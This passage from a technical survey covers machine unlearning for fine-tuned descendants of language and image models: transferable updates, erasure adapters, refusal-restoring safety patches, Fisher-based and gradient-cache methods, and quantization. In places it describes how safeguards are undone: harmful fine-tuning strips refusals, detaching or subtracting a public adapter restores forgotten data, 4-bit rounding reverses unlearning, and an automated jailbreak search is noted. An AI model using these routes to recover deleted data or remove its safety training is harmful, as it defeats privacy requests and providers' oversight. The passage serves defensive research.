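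Their method sets selected weights to zero. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, one version of it moved the weights by a distance of 81, while an older pruning method moved them by 121. Ordinary unlearning methods move them by 0.6 to 0.9. The two resulting models had about the same general ability, but after further training, the extraction strength of the forgotten text was lower with the new method (0.157) than with the old one (0.203). Both models were less useful than the retrained reference, with utility scores just under 0.5 compared with 0.6.

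Chen and colleagues explain the result by noting that the gradient for a weight in a linear layer is proportional to the activation entering it, so training on text that doesn't activate that input doesn't change the weight. By the same reasoning, a well-placed update could transfer well. If the clinic's letters don't activate an input, then March's fine-tuning didn't change its weights, adding Δ there hardly affects how the model handles the letters, and September's training won't reverse it. But the provider would have to guess which inputs the letters use, and biographies and letters probably share many. The update might also not last, since fine-tuning erased most of AlphaEdit's edits despite a similar precaution.

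UMU suggests another way to reconcile the two aims. It trains the model so that the forgetting survives an added weight change, r, and a transferred update must likewise survive the addition of τ. A provider could therefore replace r with the fine-tuning vectors of some public descendants and train Δ to work alongside them. Nobody appears to have tried this. Li and colleagues must currently repeat the simulation for each unlearned model, and they leave reusing r across models to future work.

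Invariance regularisation might help too. In a comparison on WMDP, the NPO update pointed almost opposite to a fine-tuning vector (cosine −0.92, where −1 is exactly opposite). With invariance regularisation, the cosine was −0.64. If τ and Δ were equally long, adding them at −0.92 would cancel most of both and return the clinic's model almost to the old base, including its knowledge of the article. Vectors for unrelated tasks, such as GSM8K and WMDP, may conflict much less.

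No published experiment appears to add an unlearning update to an existing descendant, train it further and then measure both the forgetting and the descendant's own skill. The K-FADE experiment comes closest, because the update that best survived training on Wikitext also transferred best. This suggests that an update can both survive further training and transfer well, but the experiment compared only three methods, and McKinney and colleagues did not train the models again after adding the update.

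If Δ transfers well, the clinic could avoid relearning by adding Δ after training instead of before. It would keep an uncorrected copy, train it on the new letters and then add Δ once, repeating this for each new version. But the uncorrected copy would still contain the article, which may be unacceptable for a deletion request, and each round of training could move the copy further from the base model for which the provider computed Δ.

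## Can forgetting be distributed as a small adapter?

The provider can also train the update as a low-rank adapter from the start, by running an unlearning method that adjusts only the small matrices B and A. For each adapted matrix the update is then Δ = BA, and the provider publishes B and A. With the adapter attached, a layer of the clinic's model computes

y = (W0 + τ)x + BAx

Whether the clinic keeps the adapter separate or merges it, the result is θ0 + τ + Δ, the same as when the update was transferred before. Distributing the update as an adapter therefore doesn't reduce any conflict with the clinic's fine-tuning.

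### File sizes and combined adapters

An adapter of rank r for a matrix with d rows and k columns contains r(d + k) numbers. For Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-16 adapter on every linear layer works out as follows:

| Matrices in each of the 32 layers | Size of each | Numbers in the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Attention query and output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 262,144 |
| Attention key and value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 163,840 |
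| Three feed-forward matrices | 14,336 × 4,096, or the reverse | 884,736 |
| Total per layer | | 1,310,720 |

An adapter for all 32 layers has about 42 million numbers and takes 84 MB at 16 bits per number. The full difference between two versions of the model has 8 billion numbers and takes about 16 GB, roughly 190 times as much. K-FADE's update, which covers the feed-forward matrices of four layers, takes about 1.4 GB for a model like Zephyr.

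A holder who already has an adapter can combine it with the provider's. If B₁A₁ is the hobbyist's adapter and B₂A₂ the unlearning adapter, the corrected matrix is W0 + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Placing B₁ beside B₂ and A₁ above A₂ gives a single adapter with exactly this effect, whose rank is the sum of the two ranks. Adding the small matrices separately is a mistake, because

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

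and nobody trained the last two terms.

### The semi-permeable membrane

The early demonstration of a transferable erasure adapter comes from image generators. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, worked with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step while a text prompt guides them. Their adapter, the semi-permeable membrane (SPM), changes a layer's output from Wx to

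y = Wx + (v_regᵀx)v_sig

The provider trains the vectors v_reg and v_sig. The product v_regᵀx is a single number that measures how strongly the unwanted concept is present in the layer's input, and the layer adds the correction v_sig in proportion to it. If the product is zero, the output doesn't change. The formula is equivalent to (W + v_sig v_regᵀ)x, so an SPM is a rank-1 adapter. It adds about 0.05% to the model's size.

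To erase a concept such as the cartoon dog Snoopy, Lyu and colleagues compare the noise ε that the original model predicts for the prompt "Snoopy" with the noise it predicts for an empty prompt. They train the adapted model to respond to "Snoopy" with

ε(empty) − η[ε(Snoopy) − ε(empty)]

If one entry of the prediction is 3 for Snoopy and 1 for the empty prompt, then with η = 1 the new target is −1. The Snoopy prompt used to raise this entry by 2, and the model now learns to lower it by 2 instead, which steers the image away from Snoopy.

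This alone would damage images of other concepts, so training includes a second loss, called latent anchoring. It samples other concepts from the space of text encodings and penalises any change in the model's predictions for them. The probability of sampling a concept is proportional to 1 minus the absolute value of its cosine similarity to the target, so a concept with a similarity of 0.2 is eight times as likely to be sampled as one with 0.9. This weighting protects distant concepts and lets near-synonyms of the target change.

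At inference, a gate multiplies the correction by γ, which is the larger of two scores: the similarity between the encoding of the whole prompt and that of the concept's name, and the share of the name's tokens that appear in the prompt. A long description of a night sky "in the style of Van Gogh" has a similarity of only 0.46 to the painter's name, but it contains the whole name, so γ is 1.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model the adapters were trained on, SPM erased concepts less thoroughly than ESD, an earlier method that fine-tunes the model's own weights, but it also changed other concepts less. Erasing Snoopy lowered a score for how closely the images matched his name from 74.4 to 55.5 with SPM and to 44.5 with ESD. It also changed images of Mickey Mouse by 28 with SPM and 129 with ESD on FID, a standard measure of difference between sets of images.

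Lyu and colleagues then attached the same adapters, without retraining, to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and to three popular community models: Chilloutmix, Realistic Vision and Dreamshaper. This directly tests whether forgetting transfers to public fine-tunes made by other people. The evidence is sample images, in which the unwanted concepts disappear and the rest of the picture mostly stays the same. An appendix on nudity adds more Chilloutmix image pairs but no success rates. The 85.3% reduction in nudity they report is for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

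The samples also include partial failures. After erasure of "cat", human-like cats in the community models often turned into people who still had cat ears. In one community model, the nudity adapter failed to clothe the figures at a strength of 1.0 and succeeded only at 2.0. Lyu and colleagues also list 2.0 as their setting for the main nudity experiments, so the transfer may not have weakened the adapter. There are too few pictures to tell how often a holder would need to raise the strength.

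The method would save a provider a good deal of work if the transfer is reliable. Training one SPM takes 1.2 hours on a single processor, however many models later use it. ESD takes 0.7 hours for each concept in each model, so SPM takes less time once two models need the same concept removed. However, Ziv and Sharif found poor transfer in accelerated image generators, which is a reason for caution.

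More recent adapters have more elaborate gates. *Gaussian Core LoRA* (Gong, Chen et al., 2026) argues that a broad concept such as violence covers several kinds of scene, and that one fixed correction fits some of them badly. Its adapter groups the prompts for a concept into clusters and adjusts the correction according to the clusters a new prompt resembles. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, it lowered the share of unsafe images from 55.0% to 0% for sexual prompts and from 39.5% to 5.5% for violent ones. The method also worked in two newer image models with different architectures, SDXL and FLUX, but these experiments don't test whether a finished adapter works in a fine-tuned descendant.

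A holder can't merge such a gate into the weights, because the correction changes with every prompt. Tests of SPM without its gate give an idea of the side effects of dropping it. With Mickey Mouse as the target, removing the gate strengthened the erasure, lowering the match score from 63.0 to 53.7, but it also more than doubled the change in images of dogs, from 7.4 to 16.5.

### Adapters that unlearn in language models

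Language models are harder to correct with a small adapter. Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, tried to remove 32 memorised passages from GPT-Neo models. They compared gradient difference with a milder loss of their own. For each word of the passage, their loss is

1 + p(correct word) − p(most likely other word)

Minimising it replaces the memorised word with the next best candidate. Gradient difference has no such limit and can go on raising the forget loss indefinitely. These are the results for the 2.7-billion-parameter model:

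| Method | Weights trained | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Dialogue score | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 52.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| Gradient difference | All | 51.8 | 12.7 | 17.9 |
| Gradient difference | Rank-16 adapter | 45.9 | 6.7 | 61.1 |
| New loss | All | 51.8 | 12.9 | 10.7 |
| New loss | Rank-16 adapter | 49.6 | 8.5 | 22.2 |
| New loss with special starting values (LoKU) | Rank-16 adapter | 49.6 | 10.7 | 16.0 |

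With either loss, the ordinary adapter did much more damage than full training. Cha and colleagues suggest that an adapter with random starting values is too constrained to make precise changes, so it needs more training, which harms other abilities. Adapters attached only to the attention query and value matrices, a common choice for fine-tuning, didn't make the model forget enough within 20 rounds of training, while adapters on the feed-forward layers succeeded more often.

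LoKU, the full method, initializes the adapter with the part of each weight matrix that matters more for the forget set than for the retain set. Before training, it subtracts this part, B\*A\*, from the frozen matrix W0, leaving W0 − B\*A\*. The trained adapter, BA, is meant for this reduced matrix. A holder who attaches it to the original matrix gets W0 + BA, which includes an extra B\*A\*. The correct update to the original matrix is BA − B\*A\*. The provider can publish this as one adapter, but its rank doubles, so a rank-16 file for the Llama model would grow from 84 MB to 168 MB.

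Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, use an ordinary adapter and change the training procedure. Before each forgetting step, BLADE takes several steps on the retain set to repair earlier damage. The forgetting step then makes the model less certain of each word in the forget set. For a vocabulary of V words, the loss for one word is

max(0, c log V − H)

where H is the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, and c is a fraction between 0 and 1. Once the prediction is uncertain enough, the loss is zero and training leaves that word alone. If the loss on retained text exceeds a limit, BLADE also raises the penalty for further damage and lowers it again only slowly.

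On TOFU, BLADE scored at least 0.80 on a combined measure of usefulness and low recall of the forgotten answers. However, on the 1% task, the reference model retrained without the forgotten authors scored only 0.655. Such a model can still guess some of the wording, so a higher score may mean that BLADE suppresses more than retraining would. A more useful result for a provider with monthly deletion requests is that BLADE stayed stable through four successive rounds of unlearning on a collection of news articles, where its strongest competitor collapsed.

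*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) proposes a third design, which inserts a square matrix, I + E, after the feed-forward part of several middle layers. When E = 0, the matrix changes nothing. To avoid damage, the method runs the base model on the retain set, records the feed-forward outputs h, and finds the directions in which they are very small, known as the approximate null space. It allows E to respond only to those directions.

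Suppose the activations have two entries, and retained text always gives (5, 0) while the forget set gives (3, 2). If E responds only to the second entry, it can change the forget set's activations and leave the retained text exactly as it was. Within this restriction, the method minimises

‖(I + E)H_F + A_F‖² + λ‖E‖²

The columns of H_F are the activations on the forget set. The columns of A_F are altered versions of these activations that make the original answers more likely, so the loss pulls the activations towards the opposites of the altered versions. The formula has an exact solution for E, and a low-rank variant finds an approximate one by training. For a 7-billion-parameter model with seven adapted layers, the full version would take about 235 MB at 16 bits and the rank-32 variant under 4 MB.

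The forgetting is modest. On the 1% TOFU task with Llama 2 7B, the full version reached a forget quality of 0.027, short of the 0.05 threshold, and on the 5% task all versions fell far short. In Zephyr, it lowered the score on dangerous biology from 64.5% to 37.0%, compared with 30.1% for K-FADE. Accuracy on related MMLU subjects also fell, from 60.8% to 48.7%.

The protection could weaken on a descendant because it depends on the base's activations. If fine-tuning had moved the activations for the clinic's letters from (5, 0) to (5, 1), E would change them half as much as it changes the forget set. Unlike a fixed Δ, this adapter's update also varies with the model's weights. If W is the base's last feed-forward matrix, the adapter adds EW to the base but E(W + τ) to the clinic's model, so the clinic's model receives an extra change, Eτ, that the provider never tested.

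In the reported tests of LoKU, BLADE and the null-space adapter, researchers applied each adapter to the model they had trained it for. These tests show that an adapter can hold a forgetting update, with some loss of quality, but they do not show whether the adapter works on a fine-tuned descendant of that model.

### Safety patches for fine-tuned models

There is much better evidence of transfer for patches that restore refusals. Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning often weakens this behaviour. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, train one adapter per base model and add it unchanged to the models that customers have fine-tuned. Its training alternates between two steps:

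1. With the adapter switched off, fine-tune the base a little further on harmful answers and ordinary tasks, as a customer might.
2. Freeze those weights, switch the adapter on, and train it to restore refusals while preserving the ordinary tasks.

The adapter therefore has to work on a long series of increasingly altered models. The researchers tested it on full fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, using customer data that was not used to train the adapter. After training on purely harmful examples, the models without the adapter gave safe answers to 2–18% of harmful prompts. With it, both models gave safe answers to 100% of harmful prompts, whichever of the three harmful datasets they had been trained on. On three ordinary tasks (summarising conversations, writing database queries and solving maths problems), accuracy in models fine-tuned on harmless data changed by at most half a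 percentage point.

RESTA, an older patch, uses the same arithmetic as negation. It fine-tunes a copy of the base to be unsafe and subtracts the resulting weight change. In *TRACE*'s comparison, raising RESTA's strength lifted the safety of a harmful fine-tune from 10.5% to 74.4%, but cut the score of a harmless one from 50.4% to 6.3%. The new patch achieved 99.7% and 50.4% with no adjustment. RESTA reached 97.8% safety and a score of 46.3% when it used the new patch instead of its own, so most of the improvement came from how the new patch was trained. With the new patch, safety also stayed at or above 98.7% when the harmful fine-tuning ran longer, from 5 to 30 passes through the data.

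Other methods skip the training and use a refusal direction, which is the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) extracts this direction once from the original chat model, turns it into a rank-1 adapter and attaches it to public fine-tunes. Eight models related to Llama 3.2 1B scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than the original chat model, and 9.5 points lower on knowledge and reasoning. The adapter raised their safety scores by 8.5 points but barely changed their knowledge and reasoning scores. In a smaller group of Qwen models, gains in safety came with more unnecessary refusals or weaker general ability.

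SPECTRA, from Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, fits the correction to each descendant. If r is the refusal direction of the original model, the new weights are

W′ = W + α r rᵀΠW

where Π keeps only the output directions that are most active when the descendant reads harmful prompts. The correction is therefore strong on those prompts and weak on others. In a simpler version without Π, Chhabra and colleagues tested a medical fine-tune of Llama 2 against an automated search for text that makes a model comply. Injecting the original model's direction lowered the attack's success rate from 31% to 4%, while the medical model's own direction lowered it only to 25%. The original direction worked best in the layer where the medical model now handled refusals. A holder would have to find this layer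 by running test prompts through the descendant.

These results show that a small file from the provider can correct full fine-tunes that were not used to create it, at least for some behaviours. But a refusal patch strengthens an existing behaviour of the original model, one that a single direction in the activations can largely control. Forgetting an article instead requires disrupting specific associations in both the base and the descendant.

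The training method in *TRACE* may be more useful for unlearning than the patch itself. A provider could fine-tune the base on varied harmless tasks in step 1 and replace the refusal examples in step 2 with an unlearning loss. The adapter would then have to produce forgetting across many simulated descendants. This would take the provider more computing time but require nothing from the clinic. The forgetting might still transfer less well than refusals do, and the provider would have to test it on real descendants not used in training.

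### Should the adapter stay detachable?

Removing an unlearning adapter immediately restores the knowledge, and researchers disagree about whether this is a benefit. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues count it as one because a provider can undo a faulty update, diagnose a problem and handle later requests from an intact model. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* also objects to editing the original weights because the edits are hard to reverse. But it criticises prompt and output filters because the unchanged model may still reveal the forgotten material, and the same criticism applies to its own adapter if someone can detach it. Gong and colleagues write that one way to get around such filters is to switch off a module, but a user with the files could also switch off Gong and colleagues' adapter.

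A separate adapter is convenient for the clinic. The clinic can detach it before training on new letters in September and reattach it afterwards, which avoids relearning in the same way as adding Δ after training. If the provider issues a better version, the clinic can replace the old one exactly. With a new deletion request every month, however, a year's twelve rank-16 adapters would take up about 1 GB, and their side effects could accumulate. In the SPM experiments, erasing three cartoon characters instead of one raised the change in images of legislators from 7.4 to 20.7. The provider could instead train a single new adapter on all the requests so far, but it would have to keep or recover the older forget sets.

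The drawback is that the model's main weights still contain the article. If a colleague copies the model without the adapter, or software fails to load it, the old behaviour returns without an error message. This may be tolerable for a precaution against harmful answers, but it is unsuitable for a request to delete someone's data, because the clinic can recover the data at any time.

Merging the adapter into the weights and deleting the uncorrected copies prevents such accidents, but it doesn't stop someone who wants the knowledge back. If the adapter is public, anyone with the merged model can subtract BA and recover the old weights, apart from rounding errors. They could also download an old copy of the base. The published adapter may also give clues about what the provider removed. A company that hosts its customers' models, as in the setting for *TRACE*, can keep both the weights and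 the adapter private, so only the company can reverse the correction.

Detaching an adapter can also remove knowledge, if the knowledge is in the adapter. In *MAAT*, Yagnik, Gaur and colleagues (2026) taught models new facts through an adapter and then tried to remove half of them. Subtracting the whole adapter from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model removed 99.8% of the unwanted facts but kept only 0.4% of the rest. Their method edits selected parts of the adapter and then repairs the damage. It removed 77.4% of the unwanted facts and kept 71.6% of the rest. A hobbyist whose own adapter had learned the article would need this kind of edit as well as the provider's update, because the provider's adapter targets only what the base model had learned.

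## Can holders work out their own update without the data to be forgotten?

A published Δ makes the same change to every descendant. The provider could instead publish a summary of how strongly the model's predictions on the forget set depend on each weight. Each holder would combine this summary with measurements of their own model to compute a correction for that model, so the clinic would never need to see the article. *Fishers Harvest Parallel Unlearning in Inherited Model Networks* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a method, Fisher Inheritance Unlearning (FIUn). The paper was later retitled *Parallel Unlearning in Inherited Model Networks*.

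### Fisher information

The summary consists of Fisher information, which measures how much a weight matters to a set of data. For each example, the provider finds the gradient of the log-probability of the correct answer with respect to the weight, then squares these gradients and averages them:

F = average of (∂ log p / ∂w)²

If a weight has gradients of 2 and −2 on two examples, F is 4. The plain average of the gradients would be zero, which would hide the weight's effect on both examples. A high F means that a small change in the weight noticeably changes the model's answers on that data. The full Fisher matrix also has an entry for every pair of weights, but FIUn uses only the diagonal, which has one number per weight.

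### How FIUn corrects a family of models

FIUn represents a family of models as a graph, with an arrow from each model to those built from it. The correction then takes five steps:

1. Search the graph for the first models that recognise the forget data. These are the sources, and all their descendants need correcting too.
2. For each source, compute the Fisher values on the forget set and share them.
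3. For each model to be corrected, compute the Fisher values on its own training data. The holder can do this when training ends, before any deletion request.
4. If a model descends from several sources, take the largest shared value for each weight.
5. Divide the shared value by the model's own value. If the ratio is 1 or less, leave the weight alone. Otherwise, multiply the weight by 0.1 or by 1 divided by the ratio, whichever is smaller.

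The numbers in step 5 are the settings from the experiments. FIUn measures and changes only the last layer of each model. Here is the calculation for three weights in a model that descends from two sources:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared value from source A | 8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shared value from source B | 2 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Larger of the two | 8 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Model's own value | 0.4 | 2 | 1 |
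| Ratio | 20 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Multiplier | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Old weight | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.8 |
| New weight | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

With source A alone, weight 2 would have a ratio of 0.5 and stay unchanged. The rule also has an abrupt cutoff, since it removes 90% of a weight whose ratio is just above 1 but nothing if the ratio is exactly 1.

Holders don't have to wait for the parent model's correction, because every model uses the sources' values directly. All five generations of the Granite family could use one file at the same time. But this assumes that the forgotten material depends on the same weights in every generation. Liu and colleagues argue that it does, because the influence of data stays at fixed positions as models inherit from one another.

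### Tests on image classifiers

Liu and colleagues trained families of image classifiers on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and TinyImageNet (200 classes). The families simulated four situations: federated learning, in which participants train separately and a server combines their models; training divided among several machines; a chain of models that each learn additional classes; and transfer from one model to others. Each family had to forget between one and ten whole classes. They reported results for three models per family and compared them with retraining every affected model in order.

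When the task was to forget one class, accuracy on that class fell to 0% in every model. Average accuracy on the retained classes of CIFAR-100 was 94.53%, down from nearly 100% in most cases. The detailed results show that this average covers only AlexNet; with ResNet18, the other network tested on that dataset, it is 94.0%. The reported TinyImageNet average of 79.49% likewise covers only DenseNet161, while ResNet18 averaged 98.6%. Correcting a DenseNet161 model took 2 to 5 seconds, compared with 1,000 to 4,000 for retraining, but the correction time excludes computing the model's own Fisher values.

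Some descendants lost much more than their source. These are the accuracies on retained classes in the TinyImageNet chains, where every original model scored nearly 100%:

| Network | Classes forgotten | First model (%) | Later model (%) | Last model reported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 1 | 89.8 | 78.5 | 73.9 |
| DenseNet161 | 10 | 86.0 | 54.6 | 45.5 |
| ResNet18 | 1 | 98.7 | 96.3 | 96.1 |
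| ResNet18 | 10 | 99.3 | 97.5 | 98.5 |

All of these models scored 0% on the forgotten classes, so the forgetting didn't weaken along the chain, but the damage to other classes grew, at least in DenseNet161. Liu and colleagues link such losses to the size of the last layer, which is 4.3 times as large in DenseNet161 as in ResNet18. The shared values may also have suited the later models less well because those models had learned more classes. In a separate test of longer chains, Liu and colleagues report steady performance at every depth, which is hard to reconcile with the DenseNet161 figures.

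Forgetting a whole class is an easy case for this method. The last layer of a classifier has a separate row of weights for each class, so shrinking one row can stop the model from ever choosing that class. The earlier layers don't change, so they can still contain everything the model learned about how the class looks. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy on the training images but didn't test relearning or probe the earlier layers. Both forgetting and retention got worse when they applied the method to the last four layers, the last seven or the whole network.

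### FIUn and the clinic's model

The clinic has its letters, so it could compute its own Fisher values. Someone who had only downloaded the clinic's model could not, and would need the clinic to publish the values with it. Liu and colleagues suggest doing this for networks with a central coordinator, and they also assume that every participant follows the procedure.

A more serious problem is that a model's own values protect only the knowledge that its training data uses. In the transfer experiments, the descendants' training data covered new classes as well as the original ones, including those to be forgotten. The clinic's letters cover only a tiny part of its model's knowledge. Suppose a weight matters to both the article and ordinary questions about history, but hardly at all to the letters. With a shared value of 2 and an own value of 0.1, the ratio is 20 and the weight shrinks by 95%.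 The model's knowledge of history would suffer, and the clinic wouldn't notice if it tested only on letters. The provider could publish a second set of values, computed on its retain set, and for each weight the clinic could use the larger of the provider's retain value and its own. Liu and colleagues did not test this fix.

Correcting only the last layer is also a poor fit for language models. That layer has a row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, so shrinking the rows for a person's name could stop the clinic's model from writing about a patient with the same surname. The facts in the article probably also depend on earlier layers. Liu and colleagues tested only image classifiers, although a later federated experiment uses FIUn as a baseline for language models.

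### RELOAD: finding the forget gradient by subtraction

RELOAD (April 2026) deals with a different problem: unlearning methods usually require the provider to keep someone's data after that person has asked for its deletion. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, propose storing one extra file when training ends. This file, the cache, contains the gradient of the loss summed over the whole training set, with one number for each weight. The provider can then delete the article as soon as the request arrives and recover its gradient by subtraction:

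g(forget) = g(all) − g(retain)

Suppose three examples have gradients of 2, −1 and −1 for some weight. The cached sum is 0, as expected once training has converged. If the third example must be forgotten, the retained gradients sum to 1. Subtracting that from the cached sum gives −1, the gradient of the deleted example.

RELOAD uses this result in three stages. It first takes one step of gradient ascent on the forget loss. It then finds the weights that seem to fit the forget set especially well and resets them, using the score

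(|g(forget)| + ε) / (|g(all)| + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the main image experiments, RELOAD reset the 10% of weights with the lowest scores. Finally, it trains the model on the retain set to repair the damage.

RELOAD's score can select different weights than FIUn's ratio does. If a weight has no effect on the forget set, its Fisher value and forget gradient are both zero. FIUn therefore leaves it unchanged, but RELOAD may reset it. RELOAD's final stage can repair such mistakes, but it requires retained data.

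On CIFAR-100, Newatia and colleagues removed a random 10% of the training images from a ResNet-18 model. Its accuracy on those images came within 0.3 percentage points of the retrained reference, while the nearest competitor in the main comparison was 13 points away. In a second test, the model had to forget 100 images from a single class. This test included Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), the method from which FIUn takes its shrinking rule:

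| Model | Difference from reference on forgotten images (percentage points) | Accuracy on retained images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | – | 95.5 |
| RELOAD | 3.4 | 99.5 |
| SSD | 68.7 | 10.0 |

SSD ruined the model. FIUn might do better because it applies the rule only to the last layer and uses its own settings. Still, the SSD result is a reason for caution with deletion requests, which usually concern particular examples rather than whole classes.

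For language models, computing gradients over the entire retain set would take too much compute, so Newatia and colleagues dropped the cache. Instead, they ask the model questions about the people to be forgotten and use its answers in place of the forget set. A second language model writes further prompts to draw out more knowledge. On the 1% TOFU task, this version reached a forget quality of 0.40 with Llama 2 7B, and model utility rose by 0.07. On the 5% and 10% tasks, the forgetting also succeeded by this measure, but utility fell by 0.29 and 0.34. The researchers attribute the falls to having at most 195 retained examples for the repair.

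The clinic could run this version with only a list of questions and some ordinary text, but the questions would reveal whose data the provider wants to remove. In the experiments, the second model was a commercial one accessed over the internet, so a clinic that copied the set-up would send another company whatever information its own model had retained about the person. The tests also used models trained directly on information about the authors, not descendants that had inherited it.

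### Why an old cache doesn't fit a fine-tuned model

The subtraction is exact only if both sums come from the same weights. Suppose the provider cached the sum for θ0, and the clinic somehow obtained the retain set and computed its gradient at θ0 + τ. To a first approximation, the subtraction would then give

g(forget) − H(retain)τ

where H(retain) is the curvature of the loss summed over all the retained data. With a million retained examples, an average curvature of 0.01 and a weight that fine-tuning moved by 0.001, the second term is 10. If the article's gradient for that weight is 1, the error is ten times as large as the quantity the clinic wants.

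Newatia and colleagues therefore require a new cache after fine-tuning, computed over the original and fine-tuning data together. To test this, they trained a ResNet-18 model on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10.1, a similar dataset on which it had originally scored only 30.8%. They recomputed the cache and ran RELOAD, with these results:

| Source of the forgotten images | Retrained reference's accuracy on them (%) | RELOAD's difference from the reference (percentage points) |
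|---|---|---|
| Original data | 34.6 | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuning data | 32.4 | 2.9 |
| Both | 35.8 | 3.9 |

The first row is closest to the clinic's case, because the unwanted data came from the original training set and the model had since been fine-tuned on something else. RELOAD worked well there. The references were unusually weak, though. In another of the paper's CIFAR-10 tests, the reference recognised 93% of the forgotten images. The researchers also tested only a fresh cache, which worked, so the experiment doesn't show how badly an old one would fail.

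A holder who lacks the original data can't compute a fresh cache or the retain gradient. The provider can't compute the cache after deleting the article either, because the sum has to include the article. For the clinic's model, someone with all the original data and the clinic's letters would have had to compute the cache between March, when the fine-tuning finished, and June, when the article was deleted. A company that hosts its customers' models could do this, but it would need a full pass through the original training data for each model. It would also have to store a cache as large as each model, although Newatia and colleagues found that halving the cache's numerical precision made no measurable difference.

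A better option for the clinic might be for the provider to publish the forget gradient g at the base weights and an approximation of the forget loss's curvature H. The clinic knows τ, so it could estimate the forget gradient at its own weights without any of the forgotten data:

g(forget, at θ0 + τ) ≈ g + Hτ

In the earlier two-weight example, with H = diag(4, 1) and g = 0, adding Δ = (1, 0) to the descendant at (−0.5, 0) left its forget loss at 0.5. The estimated gradient at (−0.5, 0) is (−2, 0), so gradient ascent from that point moves the first weight in the opposite direction to Δ. A step of the same length as Δ raises the forget loss from 0.5 to 4.5.

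The clinic could put this gradient into K-FADE's formula, with G measured on its own letters and some general text, to get an update that accounts for both its fine-tuning and the skill it wants to keep. FIUn's shared values could be a rough diagonal version of H, if the provider computed them for every layer. Nobody appears to have tried this. The estimate becomes less accurate as τ grows, and ignoring interactions between weights did considerable damage when McKinney and colleagues tested a diagonal version of K-FADE. Publishing g and H could also reveal more about the article than publishing Δ alone.

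## What can be done for descendants that weight arithmetic cannot reach?

Adding Δ works only if every number in it has a counterpart in the descendant that plays the same role and has enough precision to register the change. Descendants can fall short in several ways:

| Problem | Typical descendants | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No shared coordinates | Distilled students, releases retrained from new random weights | Reorder Δ (same architecture only), correct the outputs, or distil again |
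| Changed shapes | Pruned models, models with added layers or a new vocabulary | Apply Δ only where the parts still correspond |
| Lost precision | Quantized copies | Correct the full-precision weights and quantize again |
| Unknown base | Models with no recorded parent | Identify the base from the weights |

An unknown base may be the easiest problem to solve. The holder can find the parent with a tool like Bin Adil and Aamir's, then add Δ as usual. If no known base matches, the model may be a distilled student.

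If a descendant's weight matrices have changed shape, the holder has to edit Δ before applying it. If pruning removed whole neurons, the holder can delete the same rows and columns from Δ. If pruning only set individual weights to zero, the holder can leave those weights at zero. New vocabulary entries have no counterpart in Δ, so they stay as they are. If someone enlarged the model by duplicating layers, the holder could apply the update to each copy, but it would then act twice. Nobody appears to have tested an unlearning update on models changed in any of these ways.

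### Small updates and 4-bit rounding

Quantization rounds each weight to a whole number of steps. With N bits, a simple version is

Q(w) = s × round(w / s), where s = (largest absolute weight) / 2^(N−1)

If the largest weight in a group is 0.8, the step s is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits. Here is what happens to a weight of 0.32 when the update lowers it by 0.03:

| Precision | Without the update | With the update | Remaining change |
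|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.32 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| 8 bits | 0.31875 | 0.2875 | −0.03125 |
| 4 bits | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Rounding to 4 bits erases the update for any weight that doesn't cross a rounding boundary. A weight of 0.26, for example, would round to 0.2 instead of 0.3 if the update took it below 0.25. Smaller updates move fewer weights across a boundary. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, ordinary unlearning moved a 1-billion-parameter model by a distance of at most 0.9, or less than 0.00003 per weight on average. If the rounded values were 0.01 apart, roughly 3 weights in 1,000 would round differently.

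In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) made language models forget news articles or the Harry Potter novels, then quantized them. With methods that also try to protect other knowledge, the models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. The table shows how closely the models' continuations matched the novels' text, scored out of 100. GA is gradient ascent, and each method protects other knowledge either by training on retained text or by penalising changed predictions on it (KL).

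| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits with SURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | – |
| Retrained reference | 14.3 | – | 13.6 | – |
| GA with retained text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| GA with KL penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 16.4 |
| NPO with retained text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 16.1 |

Two more advanced 4-bit techniques, which use sample text to reduce rounding errors, gave almost the same results on the news articles. The unlearning from gradient ascent without protection did survive 4-bit rounding, but it had also destroyed the knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

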